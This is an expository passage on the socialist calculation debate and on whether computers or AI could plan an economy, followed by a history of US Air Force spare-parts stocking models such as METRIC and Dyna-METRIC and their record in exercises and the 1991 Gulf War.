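The debate began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he argued that socialist officials would have no sound way to choose how to make goods, because nobody would trade machines or steel and so these would have no prices. He thought this would be true even if the officials knew exactly which consumer goods were most urgently needed. He accepted that people in his imagined socialist state could trade cigars for cigarettes, or for money, and that officials could see from this which consumer goods people wanted more of.

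His example was a new railway. Suppose, with invented figures, that one route takes 500 tons of steel and 300,000 hours of labour, and another takes 800 tons and 100,000 hours. The second route saves 200,000 hours but needs 300 more tons of steel, so it is the better choice only if a ton of steel is worth less than about 667 hours of labour. An engineer can't determine from the designs how much labour a ton of steel is worth, because that depends on what else the country could do with the steel and the workers.

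Counting everything in hours of labour, as many Marxists proposed, doesn't solve this. Mises imagined two products made with a raw material that takes one hour of labour per unit to produce. The first product takes two units of the material and eight more hours of work, and the second takes one unit and nine more hours. Both total ten hours, but the first uses twice as much of the material. If the material is scarce, that difference matters, and the labour total doesn't reflect it.

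Mises himself came close to the answer when he admitted that planners might value a machine "by calculating the consequence of its withdrawal". He denied only that they could express the result in a common unit such as money. A shadow price is the result of this calculation, expressed in the units of the objective function, and planners can find it without anyone buying or selling a machine. In the plywood example with two machines, the plant completes 20 pairs a day. Without the first machine it would complete about 13.3, so a day of that machine is worth about 6.7 pairs.

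By 1939 Kantorovich had shown on paper, at least for one plant, how to allocate resources rationally without market prices, which Mises thought impossible. But he knew what each machine could peel, and the Plywood Trust had told him the proportions it wanted. A national planner would need to be given the capacities and desired proportions for everything the country makes.

Mises also explained why planning can work inside a market economy. A state railway in a capitalist country can look up the price of steel, and a firm's departments can keep separate accounts because outside markets put prices on what they use. RAND's analysts relied on such market prices when they costed tankers and air bases in dollars. The optimal planners had only the prices that Soviet administrators had set.

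### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thanked Mises for making socialists take the problem seriously. His reply, *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936), proposed that the central planning board find prices by trial and error. Households would buy consumer goods freely, and the board would announce prices for steel, machines and other inputs. Managers of state factories would have to use the cheapest combination of inputs at those prices and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board would raise the price of steel if factories ordered more than the mills offered, and lower it if steel piled up.

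Suppose that at a price of p, factories order 200 − 10p tons of steel a day and mills offer 10p. The board knows neither formula. It starts at a price of 6 and adds 0.025 for every ton of shortage:

```
price    ordered    offered    shortage    price rise
 6.0       140         60         80          2.0
 8.0       120         80         40          1.0
 9.0       110         90         20          0.5
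 9.5       105         95         10          0.25
```

The price approaches 10, where orders and supply are both 100 tons. But if the board reacts five times as strongly, it raises the price from 6 to 16, finds 120 tons unsold, and cuts the price to 1, which causes a shortage of 180 tons. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange acknowledged that he had assumed the prices would settle. He also noted that real markets overshoot, as in business cycles.

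Kantorovich adjusted his plywood prices in much the same way, but he used a table of what every machine could do. Lange's board does not need one because the managers know their own factories and respond to the prices. Lange's procedure therefore addresses much of the data problem as well as the computing problem. Consumers also set much of its objective, since their purchases determine what is scarce, but the board still decides how much to invest and which public goods to provide.

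Many economists thought Lange had won. The American economist Robert Heilbroner recalled that in the 1930s it seemed enough for a board to watch its warehouses and change prices when stocks rose or fell. In 1990 he changed his mind and wrote, "It turns out, of course, that Mises was right." *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes both remarks.

The weak point in Lange's scheme is its reliance on managers to follow the rules. Hayek objected in 1940 that somebody would have to give them a reason to do so and then check whether they had. The board can see unsold steel, but not whether a mill could have made it with less coal. To find out, its inspectors would have to work out the mill's best method themselves, which would require the production data the scheme was meant to do without.

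In the posthumous essay, Lange wrote that computers had made his procedure look old-fashioned. He said his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as slow and as one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations. He conceded that some problems might be too large for any computer and proposed leaving those to the market.

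Lange's proposal to solve the equations by computer was a worse answer than his earlier trial-and-error procedure. A computer needs the numbers in the equations, which the earlier procedure had left with the managers. It also needs an objective function, which Lange mentioned only in a parenthesis, where he suggested the growth of national income over some period. National income is the sum of each good's quantity multiplied by its price, so the planners would have to decide what each good was worth before they could maximize it.

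### Facts that stay on the spot

Hayek's case rests on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A foreman knows which machine is idle and which worker could do a harder job. Such facts can be as useful as a better production technique, but they change from day to day, and most of them never reach a central office.

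Hayek thought statistics don't capture these facts because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Gosplan, for example, grouped steel tube into broad classes that didn't distinguish thick tube from thin, a difference customers cared about.

Prices get around part of this difficulty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know about the mine. Hayek thought these adjustments were imperfect but usually went in the right direction, without anybody surveying the whole economy.

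Later writers in this tradition stress that much knowledge is also *tacit*: people can act on it but can't put it into words. An experienced kiln operator may sense trouble from the sound of the kiln without being able to say what has changed. Paying managers to report honestly would let planners learn about an idle machine, but it wouldn't give them the operator's knowledge, because the operator can't put it in a report.

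Evidence from the Soviet cement industry only partly supports Hayek's argument. The industry's central marketing agency scheduled shipments well, which required little more than tonnages and rail distances, data that are easy to collect and change slowly. Gosplan did much worse at matching the strength of the cement to customers' differing needs. Central planning seems to work less well when products are more varied and conditions change faster.

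Don Lavoie (1985), in *Rivalry and Central Planning*, argued that Lange had answered a different question from the one Mises and Hayek asked. Lange took the available goods and production methods as given and looked for prices that would balance supply and demand. On Lavoie's reading, the Austrians cared about how people discover which goods and methods are worth having. Rival firms bid for the same machine because they disagree about what they can do with it, and their bidding sets its price. Lange's managers can't bid; they take the board's price and apply the rules. A manager with an unpopular idea therefore can't outbid the others for a machine and show that the idea works.

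Israel Kirzner (1988), in *The Economic Calculation Debate*, partly excuses Lange because Mises's early statements hinted at this process without emphasizing it. That seems fair, since most of Mises's 1920 essay is about comparing costs, and Lange's board does produce prices for doing that. Lavoie's argument explains what a planned economy would lack after a few years better than it explains what Lange misread in 1936. Robert Bideleux admired Lavoie's book but complained that it ignored Yugoslavia, where workers managed their own firms.

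Chile made the best-known attempt to get facts to the centre faster. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government built Project Cybersyn with the British management consultant Stafford Beer. State factories sent figures on output, raw materials and absenteeism to Santiago by telex, and a computer program there flagged unusual changes. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which trucks were still running, and directed deliveries accordingly. Many of these facts were of the kind Hayek had in mind, but the network was useful mostly because it let people send each other messages. Officials chose the deliveries themselves, without an optimizer, and in an emergency it was fairly obvious which shortages came first. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

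### How long the computer would take

Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, recalled Fedorenko, the leading figure in optimal planning, joking that a fully balanced plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years with the help of computers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a more careful estimate in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012).

Shalizi started from Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a linear program with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the plan must treat each product in each place as a separate variable. With only 1,000 places, the plan has 12 billion variables.

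The best guarantee he cited for solving a linear program has the number of steps growing in proportion to:

```
(m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε)
```

Here n is the number of variables, m the number of constraints and ε the error that the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows as n<sup>3.5</sup>, so a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 32 billion times as long to solve. If the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take about 1,000 years. Programs really took a few minutes, which would become well over 100,000 years. Because of the logarithm, accepting an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million would only halve the time.

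The estimate depends heavily on the exponent:

| Time grows as | Time for 12 billion variables, if 12 million take one second |
|---|---|
| n<sup>3.5</sup> | 1,000 years |
| n<sup>2.5</sup> | 1 year |
| n<sup>2</sup> | 12 days |
| n | 17 minutes |

The exponent of 3.5 comes from a guarantee that covers even the hardest linear programs. Theorists have since proved a guarantee with an exponent of about 2.4, which would cut the thousand years to about six months, although their algorithm is not practical. The solvers used for very large problems in 2025 and 2026 include *first-order methods*, which take many quick steps and run well on graphics processors. The time each step takes grows with the number of nonzero entries in the table of constraints. In an economic plan that table would be almost all zeros, because a shoe factory uses perhaps a few hundred of the 12 billion located goods. However,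 the number of steps varies greatly between problems and can rise sharply when the planner wants a precise answer.

Shalizi considered whether an economy's structure might make the planning problem easier to solve. He looked mainly at splitting the problem into independent parts, and rejected this because every industry draws on the same pool of labour. But a table can be nearly empty even if a few rows, such as the one for labour, connect every industry. The thousand-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a linear plan would take to compute today.

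His point about fixed costs has held up better. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries, so a planner can only schedule whole flights. Linear programs allow fractions of a flight, and problems that require whole numbers can take exponentially longer to solve. Solvers handle many of these problems at the scale of a firm, but no known method works reliably on all of them. High fixed costs are also a problem for markets because they tend to produce monopolies.

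Planners also can't save computing time by calculating only the prices and letting firms do the rest, as the optimal planners hoped, because finding the optimal prices is as hard as finding the optimal plan. Shalizi suggested a cruder approach: cut the economy into pieces and have a separate computer plan each one, ignoring most of its effects on the others. Each computer would then be much like a firm, and their uncoordinated mistakes would look like what socialists call the anarchy of the market.

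### Who sets the weights

Even with unlimited computing, planners would still need an objective. In Kantorovich's kind of plan, the objective is a weighted sum of outputs, so somebody has to decide how many towels a diaper is worth. Taking the assortment of outputs as given, as Kantorovich did, avoids the weights by fixing the proportions, such as three diapers for every towel. But as Shalizi points out, somebody still has to choose the proportions.

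A firm doesn't have this difficulty, since it can compare diapers and towels by the profit on each. A national planner can't do the same, because planners set the prices used to calculate profit and could raise the total by changing them. Money is also a claim on other people's goods, and an economy as a whole gains nothing by accumulating claims on itself.

Shalizi thinks the planners would have to invent most of the weights, because no one has real preferences over billions of goods. This somewhat overstates the work, since planners need weights only for the goods that people finally use and can value inputs such as ball bearings and sheet steel with shadow prices. They could also cover many goods with a simple rule, such as giving a coat the same weight in every city. But that rule is itself a questionable judgment, because a winter coat matters more in Smolensk than in subtropical Sochi.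 Nove called such judgments *planners' preferences*.

Citizens couldn't read a plan with billions of entries, so they would have to vote on summaries. Suppose they choose a plan with 10 percent more clothing over one with 10 percent more furniture. The planning staff must still decide whether the clothing will be children's coats or men's suits, and which towns will get it. These decisions depend on values as much as the vote did, and there are so many more of them that even a dictator would have to delegate them.

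Legislatures also vote on broad budgets and leave the details to officials, yet few people think this makes public budgets impossible. The arrangement is tolerable because the people affected can complain and the officials can revise the details. Shalizi thinks any plan would need similar correction once the goods arrived, even one that everyone voted for, because people misjudge what they want. He knows of no source of correction as rich as seeing what sells, though he admits that he can't prove a better procedure is impossible.

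A defender of planning can reply that markets have an objective too, and not an attractive one. They count what people want only as far as people can pay for it. Suppose that 100 loaves of bread are for sale, one buyer has $900, the other has $100, and both spend all of it on bread. The price will be $10, and the buyers will get 90 loaves and 10. A planner would choose the same division by maximizing:

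```
9 × log(loaves for the first buyer) + 1 × log(loaves for the second buyer)
```

The logarithm means that each extra loaf matters less to someone who already has many. The weights of 9 and 1 come entirely from the buyers' money. A planner who announced such weights would struggle to defend them.

Shalizi agrees with this reply and puts it more harshly: under these values, the whims of the rich count for more than the needs of the poor. Mises had already conceded a related point, that a company calculating the profit on a waterworks can't count the beauty of the waterfall it will spoil, except through lost tourism. He thought people could weigh the waterfall against the money themselves, but they can do so only if someone with the power to stop the waterworks cares about the view.

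The reply refutes the idea that markets are neutral, but it doesn't give the planners an objective. In a market nobody has to write the weights down, because each buyer decides only what to do with his or her own money. The weights are also easy to change. If a government gives both buyers $500, each gets 50 loaves, and the government doesn't have to decide what a loaf is worth. This is why Shalizi wants a fairly equal distribution of money alongside markets, and Lange wanted something similar. Redistributing money doesn't help with the waterfall or national defence, which people can't buy individually, so somebody has to choose the weights for those under any economic system.

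### The dispute over AI planning

Faster computers and machine learning have revived the argument. Duncan Foley, an American economist, wrote in 2020 that electronic computers could in practice tackle the problem Mises had posed. His larger complaint is that the debate leaves out the social relations through which people organize production. None of the three objections covers these relations.

Boettke and colleagues answer that Foley has misread the problem as one of solving for equilibrium prices. They defend Mises's view that people need market prices to tell which projects are worth their cost, and Lavoie's view that the market process produces those prices. Their argument is about where the data come from. They deliberately don't dispute the aims of socialism, only whether planning can achieve them.

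The economist Lynne Kiesling makes two of the three objections in *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem. She argues that the data a computer stores are only a partial substitute for knowledge, which includes perception and judgment. On the objective, she quotes Stephen Phelan's remark that "Humans tell the AI what to care about", such as winning at chess or not hitting a pedestrian. She concludes that AI can't do economic calculation without human input.

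Her conclusion rules out less than it seems to. Most advocates of planning expect people to choose the goals, and a program could estimate many of the weights from what people have bought in the past. Estimating them becomes harder after the plan replaces the shops, because past purchases would show only what people wanted at the old prices and from the old range of goods, and no new purchases would come in to correct the estimates. A planner who keeps a market for consumer goods, as Lange proposed in 1936, avoids much of this problem.

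Spyridon Samothrakis, a computer scientist, favours a limited form of planning alongside markets. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, flatly rejects the objection about computing. He cites work on solvers that can approximately handle trillions of states when the problem has regularities, as shoe sizes do. The calculation he has in mind is the standard *input–output* model:

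```
x = Ax + d
```

Here d is what final users should receive, A lists what each product needs from the others, and x is what the country must produce. Suppose making a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, and making a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel. To deliver 90 tons of steel and 50 of coal to final users, the country must produce 100 tons of each. As with the Air Force's triangular models, d determines the answer, so this is easier than the optimization Shalizi was estimating. The model takes d, which contains all the planners' preferences, as given.

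Samothrakis worries that the table contains only existing products. Even if its plan succeeded, a country that planned from its 2023 table would still be making only 2023's products in 2030. Lavoie made a similar argument, but Samothrakis supports planning. He also expects gaming, since a factory ordered to make 100 loaves has a strong incentive to cut corners on the bread, and more detailed orders would lead to more sophisticated cheating. He therefore wants planners to concentrate on basic necessities and on simple goods with many uses, such as tools and processed materials, and to let people find new uses for them. This also makes the objective easier to state, because far fewer goods need a weight.

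He wrote in 2023 that machine learning had so far failed to capture tacit knowledge. As a general claim, this is out of date, because AI systems now do much skilled work that nobody has reduced to rules. A model trained on recordings of many kilns might well learn to detect what an operator hears. If this morning's fuel arrived wet, the model would still need that information from a sensor or from an operator with no reason to hide it. AI may therefore help more with tacit skills than with Hayek's facts of time and place.

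In *Planned Economies* (2021), an online notebook, Shalizi names the scale of the computation and the planner's objective as the two main obstacles to planning. He disputes Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who argue that computers can plan a whole economy, and Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, who see large companies such as Walmart as evidence that planning works. Walmart plans on an enormous scale, but because it buys its supplies at market prices and aims at profit, it gets from outside much of the data and nearly all of the objective, which a national planner would have to produce itself.

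Shalizi accepts planning within such limits and considers it unavoidable for firms and for roads, dams and power grids. He adds that a nonprofit organization can also plan if its mission is clear, because it can then minimize the cost of carrying out that mission.

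## Stocking spare parts for US military aircraft

The US Air Force has used optimizers since the 1960s to decide which spare parts to buy to keep its aircraft able to fly, which is about as clear a mission as a public body can have. Most of the money goes on expensive parts that the Air Force repairs and uses again. When such a part fails, a mechanic replaces it with a spare and sends the broken unit for repair. If no spare is in stock, the aircraft may have to wait. In 1966 the Air Force had about $5 billion invested in these parts but couldn't afford to cover every possible failure, so planners had to decide whether to spend the next dollar on, say, a radar or a pump.

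### Three scores for the same purchase

A planner can score a stock of spare parts in at least three ways. The *fill rate* is the share of requests that the storeroom fills immediately. The planner can also try to minimize the average number of *backorders*, which are requests still waiting for a part. *Availability* is the share of aircraft able to fly, and it is the closest of the three to what the Air Force wants.

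Suppose a base with ten aircraft has money for two spares. Parts A and B cost the same, and every aircraft carries one of each. Mechanics request A ten times a month and B once a month, but A takes three days to repair and B takes 30, so on average one unit of each part is in repair. If failures occur at random, the number in repair follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard formula for counts of random events. For each part, the chance is 37 percent that no unit is in repair, 37 percent that one is, and 26 percent that two or more are.

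With one spare of a part, the storeroom can fill a request only if no unit is in repair, so it fills 37 percent of requests. A second spare raises that to 74 percent. Buying two of A fills 74 percent of the requests for A and none for B, which is 67 percent of all requests, since ten in eleven are for A. Buying one of each fills 37 percent overall.

Backorders are the units in repair beyond the number of spares. They average 1 for a part with no spare, 0.37 with one spare and 0.10 with two. If shortages fall on aircraft at random, the share of aircraft able to fly is roughly the chance of missing neither part:

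```
two of A:      (1 − 0.104/10) × (1 − 1.000/10) = 0.89
one of each:   (1 − 0.368/10) × (1 − 0.368/10) = 0.93
```

| Purchase | Requests filled at once | Average backorders | Aircraft able to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of A | 67% | 1.10 | 89% |
| One of each | 37% | 0.74 | 93% |

An optimizer that maximizes the fill rate buys two of A, which leaves more aircraft grounded, because the fill rate counts a one-day wait and a one-month wait as the same failure. Buying one of each instead cuts the average wait for B from 30 days to 11 and raises the average wait for A only from about 0.3 days to 1.1.

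Craig Sherbrooke, an analyst at RAND, made this argument for counting backorders. In *METRIC*, Sherbrooke (1966) accepted that the fill rate was sometimes an adequate proxy. In an earlier RAND example with a single base, where every part took equally long to repair, the choice of score made almost no difference to the stock. The fill rate misleads when repair times differ or when a central depot supplies several bases. With a depot, maximizing the fill rate puts nearly all the spares at the bases, so a base that runs out waits a very long time.

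The fill rate also depends on what counts as "at once". If planners accept a delay of a couple of days, the stock that gives the highest fill rate changes, and as they accept longer delays, it comes to resemble the stock with the fewest backorders. Sherbrooke admitted that backorders were harder to measure objectively, because someone has to count them at random moments. *Description of the Computer Program for METRIC* (Close and Gillen, 1969) describes a program that minimized backorders but also calculated fill rates.

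### How METRIC chooses what to buy

METRIC, the Multi-Echelon Technique for Recoverable Item Control, covers two echelons of supply, the bases and a central depot. It minimizes the total expected backorders across all the bases for a given budget. Depot shortages count only if they delay supplies to a base. This simple rule avoids suboptimization, which here would mean improving the depot's own performance at the bases' expense.

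For each part at each base, the model needs the average number of units in resupply, meaning in repair or on their way from the depot. Two formulas then give the value of a spare:

```
average in resupply       = requests per month × average months to replace a unit
cut from one more spare   = chance that more units are in resupply than there are spares
```

The second formula works because an extra spare removes one backorder whenever the shelf would otherwise be short, and nothing at other times. Sherbrooke's program used a generalized Poisson distribution that lets requests arrive in bunches, but the steps are the same:

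1. For each possible stock at the depot, calculate how long the bases wait for a replacement.
2. For each base, calculate the expected backorders with no spares, one spare, two spares and so on.
3. Hand out spares to the bases one at a time, each to the base where it cuts backorders most.
4. For each total number of spares, keep the split between depot and bases that leaves the fewest backorders.
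5. Across all parts, buy next the part that cuts backorders most per dollar, and stop when the money runs out.

The first step matters because depot stock can greatly shorten the wait. Suppose a base has to replace two broken units a month. It repairs half of the broken units itself in a quarter of a month and sends the rest to the depot. Depot repair takes one and a half months, and shipping takes half a month. The base then has an average of 0.75 units in resupply if the depot always has a spare ready, and 2.25 if the depot never does.

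The last step brings in price, which Air Force policy at the time left out of the calculation. Suppose part C costs $10,000, part D costs $40,000, and each averages one unit in resupply. The model buys them in this order:

| Next purchase | Cut in backorders | Cut per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First C | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Second C | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| First D | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Third C | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second D | 0.26 | 0.07 |

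The Air Force would buy three spares of part C and one of part D with $70,000. Buying one spare at a time works because each further spare of the same part helps less than the one before. This may not hold when stock is divided between the depot and bases, and METRIC then counts several units as a single purchase. Expensive parts end up with less protection than cheap ones, so Sherbrooke advised the depot to repair the expensive parts first.

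METRIC lists the best stock for each budget, and managers choose a point on the list without having to put a price on a backorder. The reduction in backorders per extra dollar at that point is roughly the shadow price of the budget. Managers still have to decide how much readiness is worth, but they can see what more of it would cost.

The answer depends on forecasts of how often parts fail, and using a single best guess makes shortages look rarer than they will be. With two spares and an average of one unit in resupply, expected backorders are 0.104. Sherbrooke then supposed that the true average was equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The best guess is still 1, but expected backorders rise to 0.149, because backorders increase more at 1.5 than they fall at 0.5. METRIC therefore combined engineers' estimates with observed failures and accounted for the uncertainty in the result.

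### From missing parts to grounded aircraft

A backorder, as Sherbrooke defines it, usually means that an aircraft is missing a part, so backorders are a closer proxy for availability than the fill rate. In a calculation with data for the F-111 bomber, choosing stock to minimize backorders kept the number of grounded aircraft within 1 percent of the lowest possible on the same budget. But backorders and availability can diverge for several reasons.

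Some parts matter more than others. METRIC could weight parts by importance, but Sherbrooke suggested treating them all as equally essential at first. Parts also contain other parts. If a spare radar is on the shelf, a shortage of one of its circuit boards doesn't ground an aircraft yet. *A Model for a Multi-Item, Multi-Echelon, Multi-Indenture Inventory System* introduced MOD-METRIC, which calculates stocks of assemblies and their subassemblies together.

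Mechanics can also take a working part from an aircraft that is already grounded, which the Air Force calls *cannibalization*. Suppose five aircraft each lack a different part. Mechanics can take the four parts the others need from one aircraft, so that those four can fly. If all five lack the same part, cannibalization doesn't help. Both cases have five backorders, but the second leaves four more aircraft grounded, so a planner who expects cannibalization should avoid deep shortages of any single part.

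Dyna-METRIC, which Richard Hillestad developed at RAND, directly estimates how spare parts stocks affect aircraft. According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), it models the changing pace of a war, whereas METRIC assumed steady conditions. *Applying the Miniature Dyna-METRIC Model for Segmenting War Readiness Spares Kits* (DeGroot, 1988), an Air Force master's thesis, describes the system that Dyna-METRIC began to replace for wartime kits. The older system minimized a weighted average of grounded aircraft and backorders. As the number of grounded aircraft approached its goal, the weight shifted to backorders, and the system bought parts to clear them rather than to get aircraft flying. It also treated every missing subassembly as if it grounded an aircraft. For a sample F-15 squadron, the older system chose 565 kinds of part at a cost of $35.5 million, while Dyna-METRIC met the readiness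 goal with 325 kinds at $26.1 million.

DeGroot also reports a test by two other analysts, Reeks and McClish, with ten parts for a deployment of twelve F-16s. They used Dyna-METRIC to build one kit to meet a backorder goal and another to keep less than 9 percent of the aircraft grounded for lack of parts. The first kit had a 39 percent chance of meeting the 9 percent goal throughout the month, and the second had an 85 percent chance. The second kit held more than twice as many units and cost 13 percent more, so some of the improvement came from the extra money. The F-111 calculation is better evidence of how much the choice of score matters because it held the budget fixed, and it showed hardly any difference.

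Reeks and McClish then questioned the use of prices in choosing parts for the kits. They were assembling the kits from parts the Air Force already owned, so choosing a cheap part over an expensive one saved nothing. When they gave every part the same price, the kit needed ten fewer units for the same 85 percent chance, although its book value rose by $5 million. They suggested using a part's weight or volume instead of its price, since space on the transport aircraft could be the scarce resource.

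### The Coronet Warrior exercise

American fighter squadrons went to war with a *war readiness spares kit*, a set of parts meant to last up to thirty days without resupply. In 1987 Tactical Air Command, which ran much of the Air Force's fighter force, tested whether the Dyna-METRIC model could predict what such a kit would support. In the exercise, Coronet Warrior, a squadron of 24 F-15s flew at wartime rates for thirty days with its kit as the only source of parts. The squadron had its authorized number of mechanics and, by the third day, automatic test equipment to repair parts on site. In a real war, some aircraft would fly with part of their equipment broken, but the organizers grounded such aircraft because the model did not account for them.

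The model predicted that the kit would support 96.7 percent of the planned sorties. The command thought a squadron might not have time to fill its kit before a war, so it reduced the stock of the eleven parts most likely to ground aircraft. The prediction fell to 91 percent. The squadron then flew 98 percent of its planned flying hours.

The two figures are in different units, and neither measures the share of aircraft able to fly. A squadron can complete its programme with several aircraft grounded if the others fly more often. Still, the kit clearly supported the flying better than the model had predicted.

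The model's forecasts were roughly right for parts that the squadron could only replace, but it underestimated how many spares the squadron would use for parts that it could also repair. These parts failed more often than expected and had to queue for repair, whereas the model assumed that test equipment and technicians were always free. The extra failures and the queues should have grounded more aircraft than the model predicted, but technicians kept the number acceptable by choosing which parts to repair first. Mechanics also swapped the repairable parts between aircraft more often than the model had predicted, and many other parts failed less often than the Air Force's worldwide averages implied.

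A model can therefore predict overall results well and still make large errors about individual parts. DeGroot used a small-computer version of the model to predict how many of each of 61 parts the squadron would need in three successive periods of the month. Fewer than half of the predictions met his standard of accuracy, even when he used failure rates from the exercise itself. The model assumed that failures rise steadily with flying hours, but 25 of the 61 parts did not follow that pattern. Predicting demand for each part is a harder test than predicting a month's flying, because a squadron can make up for a wrong prediction about one part by repairing or swapping another.

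### Flying hours and sorties in the Gulf War

The 1991 war against Iraq, Operation Desert Storm, tested the forecasts on a larger scale. Pyles and Shulman (1995), in *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm*, found that peacetime predictions of the parts needed were frequently wrong, often by a wide margin. Soon after F-15Cs arrived in the Gulf, they had two to three times as many faults needing repair before the next mission as F-15Cs at home, while EF-111A jamming aircraft had fewer than those at home. How much a missing part mattered also depended on how the war was fought. F-117A crews needed more accurate navigation systems for their long flights, so demand for navigation parts rose. F-111 bombers attacked from medium and high altitude and didn't need their terrain-following equipment, so demand for its parts fell.

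The deployed fighters nevertheless had higher availability than in peacetime, which Pyles and Shulman credit to ample supplies and faster repair and transport. Squadrons at home gave up parts and equipment to the deployed force, and by the end of the war some of them had as few as four working pods for jamming enemy radar. A planner who counted only the aircraft in the Gulf would have seen no loss in taking pods from those squadrons, much as McKean's delivery department might see no loss in using the idle trucks in the yard.

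Forecasters had also assumed that demand for parts was proportional to flying hours. Sherbrooke's *Using Sorties vs. Flying Hours to Predict Aircraft Spares Demand* (1997) reports that in the first thirty days of the war, the F-15Cs at Tabuk, a Saudi base, flew 236 percent of their planned hours but only 85 percent of their planned sorties. For 84 percent of the parts, the forecast of demand per flying hour was more than 25 percent too high. This is compatible with the rise in faults that Pyles and Shulman found, because the average sortie was about 2.8 times as long as planned. Faults could therefore double per sortie and still fall per hour.

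Sherbrooke then analysed more than 700,000 sorties by 24 types of aircraft from 1993 to 1996. He recommended assuming that each hour after the first adds about 10 percent of a one-hour sortie's demand for parts. Under that rule, a four-hour sortie uses 1.3 times as many parts as a one-hour sortie, compared with four times as many under the old rule. He cautioned that the data included few very long flights and that the hourly increase might be nearer 20 percent for bombers, transports and helicopters.

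The Air Force had just adopted war plans with longer sorties, and under the old rule these would have raised the total requirement for kits by $1.1 billion, before subtracting parts already in stock. The rule made existing kits look so inadequate that the Air Force didn't believe the result. It stopped using the new plans to calculate purchases until someone found a solution, and then accepted Sherbrooke's analysis. The fault was in the data, not the objective, but minimizing backorders with the old forecasts would have meant buying large quantities of parts that squadrons were unlikely to need.

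RAND researchers had questioned the link between flying hours and repairs as early as 1968. The assumption had persisted partly because it did little harm in peacetime. Training flights are similar in length, so hours and sorties rise and fall together, and either will predict demand. Hours grow faster than sorties only when flights become much longer, as they did in the war. Sherbrooke also had to allow for the type of mission, because short flights that simulate aerial combat strain an aircraft more than long cross-country flights. Without that correction, longer flights can appear to use fewer parts.

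Better forecasts could remove only some of the error. In the 1980s Gordon Crawford of RAND found that peacetime demand for F-15 parts fluctuated wildly, in ways that flying time could not explain. His colleagues therefore developed DRIVE, a model to help depot managers decide which broken parts to repair first and where to send them, based on the effect on aircraft availability. Repair capacity gives some protection against forecasting errors that a stock of parts can't, because a technician who can repair several kinds of part can work on whichever one is short, while a spare radar is useful only if a radar fails.

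### Recent experience

Modern kit models still follow much the same steps. A RAND diagram in Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) shows a model that starts with predicted failures, calculates backorders and then availability, and builds the kit by marginal analysis, in which spares are bought one at a time.

The Marine Corps has reported a large gain from COLT, a model for stocking *consumables*, which are parts that units use up rather than repair. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Aviation Supply Support*, waiting times improved by 65 percent, and readiness rose by 5 to 13 percent in six of eleven aircraft groups. The article equates this with 60 more aircraft able to perform a mission. It credits COLT because the model was the only major improvement in spares during the period, but factors other than spares also affect readiness. An aircraft may also be waiting for several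 consumables at once, as the article acknowledges, so a shorter wait for one of them may not get it flying. The evidence is therefore stronger for shorter waits than for 60 more aircraft.

The Air Force has more than one measure of availability. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an aircraft is *mission capable* if it can perform at least one of its core missions and *fully mission capable* if it can perform all of them. An F-16 that can attack ground targets but can't fight other aircraft is mission capable but not fully mission capable. If commanders are judged by either rate, they can raise it by flying less, because aircraft that fly less break less. Coastal Command had the same problem with serviceability.

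The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of 15 types of US tactical aircraft met their goals for mission-capable rate in fiscal year 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Spends More, But Fighter Readiness Lags. GAO Wonders Why*. Air Force leaders replied that the rate is only one measure of readiness and that changes in how they calculate it had made it look worse. GAO later found that only one in four F-35 fighters was fully mission capable, according to the magazine's *GAO Report*. GAO doubted that the services would fully fund a plan to improve the F-35's support. The plan also didn't give the military the contractors' technical data, which it needs to repair the jets on its own.

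In 2026 GAO reported that parts shortages were also keeping tanker aircraft below their readiness goals. Some tanker bases had filled all their maintenance posts, but about 75 percent of the maintainers lacked the necessary experience, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. These audits don't isolate the effect of the stocking models, but they show why a well-chosen stock may not be enough. A model that assumes normal repair times will buy too few spares if inexperienced mechanics take longer. The Air Force has decided to stop publishing its mission-capable rates, according to Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues* (2026), so outsiders will find it harder to track readiness.

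Machine learning could improve the first step, predicting failures. The RAND material in Aerospace & Defense Technology says the Air Force might first have to automate its maintenance data collection, since gathering the data by hand for several types of aircraft may be unrealistic. It also says AI can't make up for the scarcity of wartime data or estimate truly rare events. For example, a program trained on every peacetime repair before 1991 would still have needed information about the higher altitudes from which the F-111s would attack.

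## Moving forces and supplies to the Gulf, 1990–91

The fighter squadrons' spare parts were a small share of what the United States moved to the Gulf. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and American forces began leaving for Saudi Arabia five days later. Between then and March 1991, aircraft carried nearly 500,000 troops and 560,000 tons of cargo to the region, and ships carried 3.4 million tons of cargo and 6.1 million tons of fuel, according to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992). A new program called DART sped up the planning of some of these moves. Meanwhile, thousands of containers piled up in Saudi ports, where staff often couldn't tell what was in them.

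### The list and the ships

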